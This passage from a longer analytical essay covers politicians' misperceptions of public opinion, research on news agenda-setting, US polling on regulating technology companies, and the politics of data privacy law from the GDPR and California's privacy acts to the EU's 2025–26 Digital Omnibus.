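To stay inside the window, politicians need to know what their voters want, but *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) found that they often don't. In October 2014, about 1,800 candidates for American state legislatures, including 685 sitting legislators, estimated what share of people in their districts agreed with certain policies. The researchers compared these estimates with a survey of 56,200 Americans that asked about the same policies in nearly the same words.

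| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Employers' right to refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |
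| Police questioning of suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% |

On every policy, politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were. Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats erred in the same direction, and wishful thinking cannot explain the Democrats' errors. Politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates, so they had a fair idea of how their district compared with others, but they placed nearly all districts too far to the right.

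Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear from an unrepresentative part of the public. In 2008, Republicans were 39 per cent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative in Congress. If politicians misjudge public opinion for this reason, a company or campaign group could distort a legislator's idea of her district by getting many people to call, without changing anyone's opinion.

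The politicians may have been less wrong about background checks than the table suggests. In 2016, voters in Maine narrowly rejected a proposal to extend them, and barely half of voters in Nevada approved a similar one. Both results were much closer to the politicians' estimate of 48 per cent support than to the 84 per cent found in the survey. A politician who estimates support may be thinking of how people would vote after months of advertising by opponents. Technology companies can pay for a lot of advertising, so a legislator who discounts a poll showing support for regulating them is not necessarily misreading her voters.

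Later research mostly confirms that politicians misjudge public opinion, but researchers disagree about why. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, surveyed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found the same conservative bias in all four countries on most issues. But right-wing citizens there were no more politically active than left-wing ones, so the American explanation does not seem to fit. Alexander Furnas, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, studied unelected elites. He found less sign of a conservative bias but a strong tendency to assume that the public shares one's own views, so an official who finds a proposal eccentric may think voters do too.

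The conservative bias might not apply to technology companies. Voters in both American parties want stricter rules for them, so a politician who thinks her district is more conservative than it is may still judge its opinion of Google correctly. Chris Butler and Stefaan Walgrave, who studied politicians in the same four countries as Pilet and colleagues, found that politicians judged public opinion more accurately when they thought an issue mattered to voters, but not necessarily when it really did. Legislators who regard data protection as a technical matter that interests nobody are therefore likely to misjudge what voters think about it, though loud public criticism could make them check.

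Companies may add to politicians' misperceptions of public opinion. PoliSciData's *Senior staffers overestimate conservative/Republican constituent views* summarises a study of senior US congressional staff, which found that those who relied heavily on conservative and business groups understood their constituents' views less accurately. Lobbyists might therefore win some arguments by making support for a rule look small, without showing that the rule is bad. But staff largely choose whom to listen to, and those who already doubted that voters wanted regulation may have chosen to listen to business groups.

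### Sending legislators a poll

If politicians vote against their constituents partly because they don't know what those constituents want, accurate information should change some votes. Butler and Nickerson tested this in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), using a summer 2008 session in which the New Mexico legislature considered the governor's spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted.

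The legislators responded even though the numbers were rough. If the answers were spread evenly over the state's 70 House districts, each district had about 150 of them, which gives a margin of error of around 8 percentage points. Broockman and Skovron also cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted.

Legislators talk to each other, so some who received no results may have heard about them anyway. Coppock reanalysed the experiment and tried to measure how far the information spread. After other researchers found an error in his analysis, he concluded that the experiment was too small to detect such spread.

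Better information about public opinion could affect many votes. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. But many legislators who vote against the majority know what it wants and are following their party, their donors or their own judgement, so a poll would be unlikely to change their votes.

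Polls could also sway legislators more easily in New Mexico than on a bill about technology companies, because few legislators are likely to have had other polls on a one-off set of spending proposals. On a technology bill, companies can commission their own surveys and ask, for example, whether people want to pay for services that are now free. A legislator with two conflicting polls can believe the one she prefers. Accurate information could also lose the companies' critics votes if a legislator learns that her district is less keen on breaking up a company than she had assumed.

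Even an accurate poll showing public support for stricter rules may not lead a legislator to back them, because she may doubt that anyone would reward her vote or notice if she let the bill die in committee.

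## News coverage, polls and legislative attention over time

A legislator who lets a popular bill die in committee takes a bigger risk when the issue is in the news, because more voters are likely to notice. Critics of technology companies therefore work hard to get coverage. But journalists also report what legislators are already doing and what readers already worry about, so coverage can be an effect of political change as well as a cause. Researchers have tracked news coverage, public opinion and legislators' attention over months or decades to see which changed first.

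### When news and voters agree

Research on agenda-setting largely began with a 1972 paper by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. They compared the issues news organisations emphasised during the 1968 presidential campaign with the issues voters considered important, and found a close match. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, call the 1972 paper a landmark because it shifted research from how the media persuade people to how the media direct people's attention.

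The match between news coverage and voters' priorities could not show that the coverage had changed those priorities. If a newspaper runs 40 stories on crime, 30 on a war and 10 on pollution, and its readers rank the three issues in the same order, the correlation between the two rankings is 1. It would be 1 whether the coverage shaped readers' priorities, the editor read a poll and gave readers more of what already worried them, or a crime wave alarmed the editor and the readers separately.

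Knowing which came first helps, but influence can run in both directions. Wolfe and colleagues describe how a rise in crime in the United States brought more media and public attention, which led to more policymaking in the mid-1980s and then to still more attention. The cycle continued even after crime had stopped rising. A researcher whose data began with a new law would find that politicians led the news, but might find the opposite if the data began a year earlier.

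In the early 1990s, political scientists commonly used the amount of news coverage to measure public attention, according to Wolfe and colleagues. This method assumes that public attention matches coverage, which needs to be tested because newspapers can cover a subject heavily while most people ignore it.

More coverage does not necessarily produce more laws. Wolfe found that American bills with heavy media coverage took longer to go from introduction to final passage, and that coverage had no direct effect on whether they passed. Controversial bills probably attract more reporters and also take longer, so the coverage itself may not have slowed them. Still, the result counts against the idea that publicity speeds up a bill, as it supposedly did for the Dodd-Frank Act.

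### Randomising the news

Researchers can separate the effect of news from the effect of events by randomizing when a story appears, but editors rarely allow this. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) spent nearly five years persuading 48 mostly small American outlets to cooperate, and 33 of them took part in the final experiments.

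For each experiment, the researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. Between two and five outlets agreed on a narrower subject within it and prepared articles in their usual way. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks when they expected other news to be similar, and randomly chose which week the articles would run. They compared how many Twitter posts Americans wrote about the broad policy area in each week. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

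On the first day, the articles increased the number of posts by 19.4 per cent, or about 4,400. The effect shrank over the following days and was roughly zero by the sixth. Over the week, people wrote 13,166 additional posts, an increase of 10.4 per cent relative to the whole week's posts. The researchers describe this as an increase of 62.7 per cent because they compare the week's additional posts with the volume of a single average day.

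This is still a large increase in posts for about three extra articles in small publications. About 3,300 more people than usual joined the discussion on the first day, so the additional posts did not come only from enthusiasts posting more often. The reaction was similar among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and people in different regions.

The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles. King and colleagues do not call this persuasion, because the articles may have changed some people's minds or may have prompted people who already agreed to say so. Anyone judging public opinion by what people post would have seen the same shift in either case. News can therefore change a perceived norm without changing anyone's policy preferences, as the election result in Pittsburgh did.

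The experiments may understate the effect of a big scandal. The outlets had to hold their articles until the chosen week, which ruled out breaking news, and the researchers mostly chose quiet weeks. They also looked informally at unexpected New York Times stories published when little else was happening. After one on fracking and drinking water, discussion of water quality and related issues rose by more than 300 per cent in a day. That story was not randomised, and the researchers picked it partly because it seemed likely to stand out, so the figure is only weak evidence of what a large newspaper can do.

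The 11 policy areas did not include technology, and the researchers did not check whether any legislator responded. If the effect of an article on a technology company also fades within a week, critics would need a steady supply of new stories to keep public attention on the issue while a committee drafts a bill.

Later experiments give more reason to doubt that ordinary news changes policy preferences. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments run with Focus Online, a large German news site, on just over 15,000 of its readers. The experiments covered crime, the economy, the environment and the gender pay gap. Readers saw what looked like the site's normal home page, where some saw a true news item and others a false version of it, which the researchers corrected afterwards.

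The items had a large effect on readers' factual beliefs. Crime in Germany had fallen, and 68.5 per cent of those who saw the true item said so, compared with 35.2 per cent of those who saw the false one. But the effect on attitudes and policy preferences was close to zero in all four experiments.

Experiments on corporate scandals did find an effect on policy preferences, though usually a small one. The results may differ because news of the scandals bore more directly on the policy. In the crime experiment, Anand and colleagues asked whether the authorities should be able to use facial recognition in public places, and a reader can learn that crime is falling without changing her mind about cameras. News that a bank cheated its customers is more obviously a reason for stricter rules on banks. Both groups in Germany also read about crime, so if the subject alone increased support for surveillance,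 comparing the groups would not show it.

### Congress and its most loyal followers

*Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) investigated whose attention to issues legislators follow. It compared everything that members of the US Congress posted on Twitter in 2013 and 2014, more than 650,000 messages, with posts from 36 large news organisations and four groups of citizens: a random sample of American users, people who followed major news outlets, and supporters of each party. The study identified party supporters by which members of Congress they followed.

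A computer program sorted the posts into topics, 46 of which were political issues. A statistical model called a vector autoregression predicted each group's daily attention to an issue from every group's attention to it over the previous seven days. Supporters lead on an issue if, for example, their posts on Monday help to predict legislators' posts on Wednesday after the model accounts for what legislators were already discussing.

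The researchers used the model to estimate what happens when a group that has been ignoring an issue devotes 10 per cent of its posts to it for one day. The table shows the total additional attention from members of Congress over the next 15 days.

| Group whose attention rises by 10 points | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic supporters | about 3 points | 2 points |
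| Republican supporters | 2.5 points | about 3 points |
| People who follow major news outlets | 2.25 points | 1.75 points |
| General public | 2 points | 1.5 points |

Members of Congress followed their own party's supporters most, and their influence on those supporters was weaker. When Republicans in Congress turned to an issue, for example, Republican supporters increased their attention to it by only 1.25 points. The news organisations led Congress more than they followed it, but they also tended to follow the parties' supporters, so supporters could influence legislators through the news as well as directly.

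Barberá and colleagues conclude that politicians rarely follow the general public. The table suggests a slightly different reading, since a rise in the general public's attention had between half and two thirds of the effect of an equal rise among a party's own supporters. The bigger difference is that the general public's attention hardly ever rises that much, because most people seldom post about politics. Legislators might respond to a broad public outcry over a technology company, but such outcries would be rare.

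The same problem affects the finding that the public leads Congress. Each shift in politicians' attention had less influence than a shift in citizens' attention, but politicians changed the subject more often and more sharply.

Barberá and colleagues call their results descriptive because their model cannot rule out causes it omits. For example, a court filing might reveal that a company has been selling children's location data. Angry partisans might post about it within hours, while a senator's staff spend two days checking the facts and agreeing on a statement. In the data, the partisans would lead and the senator would follow, even if she never saw their posts and would have said the same without them.

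The 46 issues did not include the regulation of technology companies. If the pattern holds for that issue too, critics would do best to win over people who already follow politicians of one party or the other. But this could make a hard issue partisan, and a law that needs votes from both parties would then be harder to pass.

### The reversal on nuclear power

Two years of Twitter posts are too short a record to capture the rise and fall of an industry's reputation. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied eight American issues over much of the twentieth century, and civilian nuclear power became their main example of a policy monopoly that collapsed. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for their best-known book, describes their method. They coded articles listed in The Readers' Guide, an index of magazines, and in The New York Times, and combined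 these with records of congressional hearings, interest groups, share prices and regulation. They also collected data on the underlying problem, which they called "reality checks", to see whether attention had changed because conditions had.

Baumgartner and Jones needed to measure the tone of coverage as well as its amount, because publicity can help an industry. In 1955, Americans expected atomic power to produce electricity "too cheap to meter". Policy monopolies often form during such waves of enthusiasm, they argue, and at the time the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Counting articles would not be enough to distinguish this period from a later wave of criticism.

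Two decades later, in their account, Americans were just as firmly convinced that nuclear power was dangerous and "somehow devious". The change was still incomplete in 1971, when 58 per cent of Americans told pollsters they would be willing to have nuclear plants in their communities, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and split promotion and regulation between separate agencies. Opponents could now argue their case before a regulator with no duty to promote the industry.

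By 1983, congressional and regulatory hearings about nuclear power had also become more frequent and more hostile, according to *Nuclear Power*, an article in the American Enterprise Institute's journal. Yet the article's survey of regulators, congressional leaders, outside experts and financiers found that most of them still supported nuclear power.

This survey is a reason not to infer politicians' opinions from the number of hearings. One committee chair who dislikes an industry can hold many hostile hearings while most colleagues keep their old views. The survey also fits Baumgartner and Jones's account, in which critics who find a new venue need not persuade the officials who ran the old one.

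The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor partly melted down, began on 28 March 1979. This was several years after the reversal that Baumgartner and Jones describe, so the accident cannot have started it. Many people would still attribute the nuclear industry's decline to the accident, which drew worldwide attention and probably hardened opposition. But in *Nuclear Power on Trial*, a paper dated 13 April 1979, Post judged that the future of nuclear power had been in doubt before the accident, mainly for economic reasons, though political opposition had also been growing.

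The order of events does not rule out accidents as a partial cause of the change in opinion, because smaller ones had happened earlier, such as a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. It also does not show that criticism mattered more than money. Rising costs could have stopped utilities from building reactors even if the public had still supported them. The effects of criticism and cost are hard to separate, because critics who win stricter safety rules or delay a licence make the next plant more expensive.

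In an experiment on how much the memory of accidents matters, Boscarino (2016) had 2,544 American adults read about nuclear power, either in general terms or with reminders of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima. The reminders had little effect on their attitudes. Most people presumably knew about at least one of these disasters, so the result is weak evidence of how they reacted when the news was fresh.

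The role of journalists is just as disputed. The Los Angeles Times also described a 13-year study of seven major news organisations, which concluded that their coverage of nuclear energy was mostly negative and unfair. The researchers could measure negativity by counting, but to call the coverage unfair they also had to decide how dangerous nuclear power was. If the dangers were real, reporters may have been reporting new evidence rather than creating a change in opinion.

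Nuclear power shows that an industry with strong government support can lose its protected position within about twenty years, and that its image can change before its most famous disaster. It does not show how often this happens, because Baumgartner and Jones were studying how powerful economic interests "can be defeated", and the other industries they chose, pesticides and tobacco, also saw their reputations collapse. To estimate how likely a technology company is to lose its position in the same way, researchers would also have to study industries that kept the rules they wanted despite years of bad coverage.

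### American opinion on technology companies

The record of public opinion on technology companies is much shorter. In November 2017, just after Facebook, Google and Twitter testified to Congress about Russian interference in the 2016 election, about 40 per cent of Americans were concerned that the government would not do enough to regulate technology companies. By late February 2018 the figure was 55 per cent, according to Axios' *Public wants Big Tech regulated*. It had risen by 20 points among independents, and 45 per cent of Republicans shared the concern.

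Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. The February poll had a margin of error of 2.5 points. If the November poll had the same margin, a difference of more than about 3.5 points would seldom arise by chance.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal came too late to cause the rise. The figure had already reached 55 per cent in the February 2018 poll, and newspapers did not break the main story until March. The figure was still 55 per cent when the pollsters asked again in November 2018, so the scandal was followed by no lasting increase in this measure. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported a 15-point increase over the previous year and listed Cambridge Analytica among the events that had made Americans more aware of the drawbacks of technology. Someone who saw only the two November polls could easily credit the scandal with the whole increase.

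The scandal may still have mattered in other ways. Without it, concern might have fallen back during 2018, or people who were already worried might have cared less about the issue. The earlier rise also has several possible causes. Axios pointed to Russian meddling, false news and fears that the companies' products were addictive. Congress had also just questioned the companies in public, so legislators may have helped create the concern they later faced.

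Since 2018, the Pew Research Center has asked whether the government should regulate major technology companies more than it does now, less, or about the same. Pew's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (2024) reports the results.

| Year | Share of Americans who want more regulation |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 51% |
| 2021 | 56% |
| 2022 | 44% |
| 2024 | 51% |

Overall support for more regulation was the same after six years of lawsuits, leaks and hearings, while the share who wanted less regulation grew from 9 to 16 per cent. Support changed more within the parties. Between 2020 and 2024, the share who wanted more regulation rose from 46 to 60 per cent among Democrats and fell from 48 to 45 per cent among Republicans, counting independents who lean towards either party.

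The parties had agreed on the subject, but the gap between them was already about that wide in 2022. If the two groups were of similar size, overall support of 44 per cent implies that only about 37 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation that year, well below their level in 2020.

This was not because Republicans had come to like the companies. In the February 2024 survey, they were more critical of them than Democrats were on almost everything except the need for new rules.

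| Opinion in February 2024 | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media companies have too much power in politics | 78% | 84% | 74% |
| Social media has a mostly negative effect on the country | 64% | 71% | 59% |
| Government should regulate major technology companies more | 51% | 45% | 60% |

At least 39 per cent of Republicans must have thought that social media companies had too much political power without wanting more regulation of technology companies. One likely reason is that their complaint was about political censorship and bias. In the same survey, 93 per cent of Republicans thought it likely that social media sites deliberately censored political views, and 71 per cent thought that the big technology companies favoured liberals. People who believe this may expect government regulators, particularly under a Democratic president, to make the censorship worse.

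Campaigners for regulation and lobbyists against it could both cite this survey accurately, because nearly four in five Americans think social media companies are too powerful but barely half want more regulation. Both could also cite the February 2018 poll, in which a majority feared that the government would do too little, but 82 per cent said that the success of American technology companies had been good for the economy.

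Even polls that ask directly about regulation can produce quite different results. In the July 2021 experiment that tested messages from officials and charities, about 70 per cent of Americans agreed that large technology companies needed stricter regulation, compared with 56 per cent who wanted more of it in Pew's survey that year. The samples differed, and so did the answer choices. Pew offers the option of keeping regulation as it is, which 31 per cent chose in 2024. Some of them would probably agree with a statement in favour of stricter rules if asked. A change between polls with different wording is therefore not reliable evidence that the Overton window has moved.

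Pew used the same wording in 2021 and 2022, so the fall in support for regulation from 56 to 44 per cent is harder to dismiss. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that scandals build such support. In the autumn of 2021, between the two surveys, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, and testified about them to the Senate. The coverage was intense and mostly hostile to the company.

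The leak may nevertheless have increased support. If it affected people as much as one article did in the first bank experiment, and a third of the public missed it, as happened with FTX, it would have raised support by about 4 points. Support would still have fallen by the 12 points Pew recorded if a growing partisan divide had lowered it by 16. The leak may also have had no effect, with the divide lowering support by 12 points.

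## Data privacy law after Snowden and Cambridge Analytica

Americans' support for more regulation of technology companies was the same in 2024 as in 2018, yet California adopted two strict privacy laws in those years. Congress adopted none, and the European Union had already approved its own law in 2016. Legislators in all three places had heard about the same two scandals. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how the agency obtained people's data from large internet companies, and in March 2018 the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Comparing the three places helps show how much a scandal's effect depends on political institutions.

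### A European bill before Snowden

In January 2012 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to replace a directive from 1995. Under the proposal, people could have their data erased or move it to another service, and a company that relied on their consent would need their explicit consent. Regulators could fine a company up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text.

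Companies tried to weaken the proposed General Data Protection Regulation. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, describes how they hired people with inside knowledge of the EU institutions. For example, a former member of the European Parliament with 15 years' service led Facebook's team. American officials joined the effort, warning that the bill would lead to job losses and slow trade. By May 2013, the committee responsible for the bill had more than 3,000 amendments to consider.

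*The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén, 2019) reports that some members copied their amendments from lobbyists. Several on the right wanted a special category for pseudonymous data, in which codes replace names, and used the same definition as the American Chamber of Commerce. Companies hoped for lighter rules on such data, although people can often be identified from it. Green members also copied amendments, from digital rights groups.

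Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green who steered the bill through the Parliament, told Le Monde on 2 June 2013 that companies were behind more than 80 per cent of the amendments that outsiders had suggested. Four days later Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, said that the level of protection in the 1995 directive was her "absolute red line", though the law she had originally proposed was much stronger than the directive.

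Prospect writes that the GDPR appeared to be "dead in the water" at this point, but the contest may have been closer. Lobbyplag, a website run by privacy activists, graded the amendments and found that 1,263 would weaken privacy, 943 would strengthen it and 953 would do neither. Excluding the neutral amendments, 57 per cent would weaken privacy. The count doesn't show which amendments would have passed, and the committees advising on the bill had already largely sided with companies, but the bill had many defenders before Snowden's disclosures.

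### What Snowden changed

Within a day of Reding's speech, newspapers reported on PRISM, an NSA programme that collected data from Google, Facebook and other companies. By July, Reding was calling PRISM "a wake-up call" and the reform "Europe's answer". Albrecht condemned foreign companies' influence on the bill. Kalyanpur and Newman, in *The GDPR transforms privacy rights for everyone*, explain that this was effective because looking captive to European business is bad for European institutions, but looking captive to foreign companies is disastrous.

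The committee approved a stronger text in October 2013 with only one vote against. In March 2014 the full Parliament passed it by 621 votes to about ten.

Rossi found that coverage of internet privacy tripled in leading newspapers in the EU's five largest countries. However, his search terms would also have picked up stories about Snowden that never mentioned the bill, so part of the increase is coverage of the scandal itself. Laurer and Seidl (2021), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, offer more direct evidence that the politics changed. They mapped the alliances among 103 participants in the debate. Before the leaks, the bill's supporters were fewer and less closely connected than its opponents, and afterwards the reverse was true.

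The head of DigitalEurope, a trade association, complained that Reding was confusing two issues, because the biggest threat to privacy was surveillance by governments. His objection had some merit, since the GDPR allows exceptions for national security, and security agencies can still get data from companies where national law permits it. A scandal about spying became an argument for regulating companies largely because Reding and Albrecht had a bill ready and presented it as the solution, much as Kingdon's theory of policy entrepreneurs would predict.

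### The law that emerged

National governments agreed on the Council's position on the GDPR in June 2015. After negotiations with the Parliament, the regulation became law in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018.

| Provision | Commission, January 2012 | Parliament, March 2014 | Final law, April 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 2% of turnover or €1 million | 5% of turnover or €100 million | 4% of turnover |
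| Consent | Explicit | Explicit, and as easy to withdraw as to give | Unambiguous, but not always explicit |
| Giving data to foreign courts and authorities | No special rule | Only under a legal assistance treaty | Similar rule (Article 48) |
| Separate category for pseudonymous data | No | Yes | No |
| Duties that depend on the level of risk, as lobbyists wanted | No | No | Yes |
| Most private settings by default | Yes | Yes | Yes |

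Even after Snowden, the Parliament's text included the category of pseudonymous data that companies had asked for. It also dropped a rule that consent does not count when one side, such as an employer, has much more power than the other.

Hildén concludes that the final law was closer to the Council's weaker version than to the Parliament's. The Council usually prevailed when the two disagreed, and public anger had little effect on it, even though Angela Merkel came out in favour of the law, which her government had fiercely opposed. Janciute, in a doctoral thesis on the GDPR, also finds that users' rights grew less than the Commission had first planned, and considers institutions more important to the outcome than any outside event.

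Rossi's account ends with the Parliament's vote in 2014. The 621 votes in favor make the victory look bigger than it was, because national governments later removed much of what the Parliament had added. Rossi may still be right that Snowden saved the law. If the Parliament had also adopted a weak text, neither side in the negotiations would have defended the Commission's original proposal.

The Parliament won most of what it wanted on fines, since the final maximum is double what the Commission proposed. Regulators have not always made much use of the higher limit. One of the first large fines, €50 million against Google in France, was about four hours of the company's revenue, compared with a maximum of about 350 hours.

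Snowden's revelations also changed the rules through the courts. Since 2000, an agreement called Safe Harbor had let American companies move Europeans' data to the United States. Max Schrems, an Austrian activist, argued that the agreement did not protect the data from the NSA. The Irish regulator rejected his complaint, but in October 2015 the European Court of Justice struck the agreement down. The European Commission negotiated a replacement, which the court struck down in 2020.

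### Were the EU's later laws coming anyway?

Culpepper told Grossmann that the Cambridge Analytica scandal helped Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, push through two further laws. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms can use their market power, and the Digital Services Act deals mainly with illegal and harmful content. Culpepper and colleagues also cite both laws as signs that governments have started to take on large technology companies since the scandal.

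The Commission proposed the two laws in December 2020, almost three years after the story broke, and they passed in 2022. If Downs is right about how quickly attention fades, the scandal alone is unlikely to explain why they passed. European authorities had also begun acting on the subjects of both laws, competition and illegal content, before the scandal. In June 2017 Vestager fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and in the same month the German parliament passed a law on illegal posts on social media.

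Some version of both laws would therefore probably have passed without Cambridge Analytica. The scandal may have made them stricter or easier to pass, especially where they concern personal data, as in the Digital Markets Act's restrictions on how the largest companies combine data from their different services without consent. The survey experiment on Cambridge Analytica cannot settle whether it had this effect, because the experiment took place after both laws had passed.

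### California's ballot measures

The scandal's influence is easier to trace in California. Californians can put a proposed law directly to the voters if they collect enough signatures. Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, was already promoting a privacy measure of this kind when the scandal broke. Culpepper told Grossmann that legislators became convinced the measure would pass. They preferred to pass a law themselves, because they could amend it later.

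The legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, and Mactaggart withdrew his measure. The act gave people the right to see the data that companies held about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. Companies immediately began trying to weaken it in the legislature. Mactaggart thought voters were still angry, so he wrote a second measure of more than 50 pages that legislators could amend only to strengthen privacy. About 56 per cent of voters approved it in November 2020.

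By Culpepper's account, the legislators of 2018 had to weigh a law they could easily change against a ballot measure they could not, as well as any fear of losing their seats. The ballot measure would have given them a reason to act even if no voter had intended to punish them for doing nothing, so their vote is weak evidence that the Overton window had moved. The 2020 result is better evidence, because voters approved a specific and strict law after companies had two years to argue against it.

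Mactaggart's measure might also have succeeded without Cambridge Analytica, since he started work on it before the scandal. His restriction on amendments binds only the state legislature. Californians could weaken the law with another ballot measure, and Congress could override it by pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules.

### Weaker laws in other states

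Companies could not defeat California's law, so they turned to other states. Culpepper says that Amazon wrote a privacy bill for Virginia and gave it to a legislator, who copied and introduced it. Virginia enacted it in 2021. In his account, companies promoted weak laws in many states to keep California's from becoming the national standard in practice, the way its car emissions rules have. By April 2026, 20 states had privacy laws. Culpepper considers California's by far the strongest and those of Utah and Iowa the weakest.

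In 2017 no state had a general privacy law, and companies presumably preferred that. Amazon had a reason to write one only once some kind of law had become likely. To that extent the critics had changed what was politically possible. But few voters could tell Virginia's law from California's, so companies had much influence over what the new laws required, as the theory of quiet politics predicts. Someone who counted only state privacy laws would greatly overestimate the critics' success.

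### Why Congress did not follow

The Snowden scandal embarrassed the American government at least as much as the companies. The NSA worked for President Obama and had tapped Merkel's phone. The revelations led Congress to end the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, which changed federal law on government surveillance but not on what companies may do.

Privacy advocates in Obama's administration also wanted a privacy law for companies, but they had no bill ready. By the time they drafted one, the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, was trying to mend relations with technology companies and insisted on consulting them closely. Culpepper told Grossmann that the consultation turned the proposal into little more than self-regulation. Privacy groups thought it too weak, the companies wanted no law at all, and it did not pass.

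In September 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed that hackers had stolen the personal details of more than 140 million Americans. Most of them had never chosen to deal with Equifax, so it was hard to argue that they had accepted the risk. Congress held hearings but did little more than let people freeze their credit files free of charge, in the same May 2018 law that loosened the Dodd-Frank Act.

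Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress about Cambridge Analytica in April 2018. Members of both parties said they wanted a privacy law, but they disagreed about whether it should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue companies. In July 2022 a House committee approved a compromise by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it, partly because Californians, including the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, feared it would replace their state's stronger protections. Those protections had given companies a reason to want a federal law but some supporters of privacy a reason to oppose one. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law when Culpepper spoke to Grossmann in April 2026.

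### Comparing the cases

Culpepper attributes the differences between Europe and the United States to timing and institutions. The table lists three conditions that might explain why a scandal led to a law in some places but not others.

| Case | Bill already moving | Way around the legislature | People ready to push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU after Snowden | Yes | The courts, for data transfers | Reding, Albrecht and Schrems | GDPR and the end of Safe Harbor |
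| California after Cambridge Analytica | No, but a ballot measure was under way | The ballot | Mactaggart | Laws of 2018 and 2020 |
| Congress after Snowden | No | None | Officials in the administration | Failed proposal |
| Congress after Equifax and Cambridge Analytica | No | None | Members with rival bills | No general law |

If a scandal is big enough, a privacy law may pass with either a bill already moving through the legislature or a way around the legislature. The GDPR passed with only the first of these and California's law with only the second. But Congress had a bill moving in 2022, less than a year after Frances Haugen's leak about Facebook, and failed to pass it.

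The third condition is the hardest to test. Failed laws have determined supporters too, and researchers may be more likely to call someone a policy entrepreneur if she succeeds. The four cases also differ in other ways. The largest technology companies are foreign in Europe but domestic in the United States, where a Senate filibuster can block bills. Four cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

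### Europe reconsiders

In November 2025 the Commission, whose original draft of the GDPR had pleased privacy groups, proposed to loosen the law. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also covers online tracking and artificial intelligence. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029.

The most disputed change was a narrower definition of personal data. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, information would no longer always count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. This would have mattered a great deal, because the GDPR does not apply to data outside the definition. Lobbyists had sought something similar in 2013, when they asked for lighter rules on pseudonymous data.

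Kaufmann, a lawyer who reviewed the proposal, reports that the EU's data protection authorities heavily criticised the new definition in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. National governments opposed it the same month. When they agreed on the Council's position on 21 October, they kept the existing definition.

The European Data Protection Board, one of the bodies behind the joint opinion, was created by the GDPR and was now helping to defend it, much as Downs would have expected. But the governments may have had their own reasons, and the timing alone does not show that the opinion persuaded them.

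The Council did accept other changes that would make it easier for companies to train AI models on personal data, including some sensitive data, and would require websites to get consent for fewer cookies. Rudl (2026) sums up the result in the title *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). Businesses were not satisfied either. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish employers' organisation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the reform had taken a step in completely the wrong direction.

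Quiet politics explains only part of this. No new scandal had put data protection on the front pages, so companies should have been able to win a dispute over a technical definition. They lost that dispute in the Council, at least for now, but made progress on AI training.

The Parliament has found it harder to agree than it did after Snowden. Noyb, a campaign group that Schrems founded, graded more than 1,000 amendments by members of the Parliament to the new package. Its *Data Privacy Ranking* (2026) gives positive scores to the Greens, the social democrats and the Left, the same groups whose amendments mostly favoured privacy in 2013. Left and right are apparently still divided on privacy, despite the near-unanimous vote of 2014.

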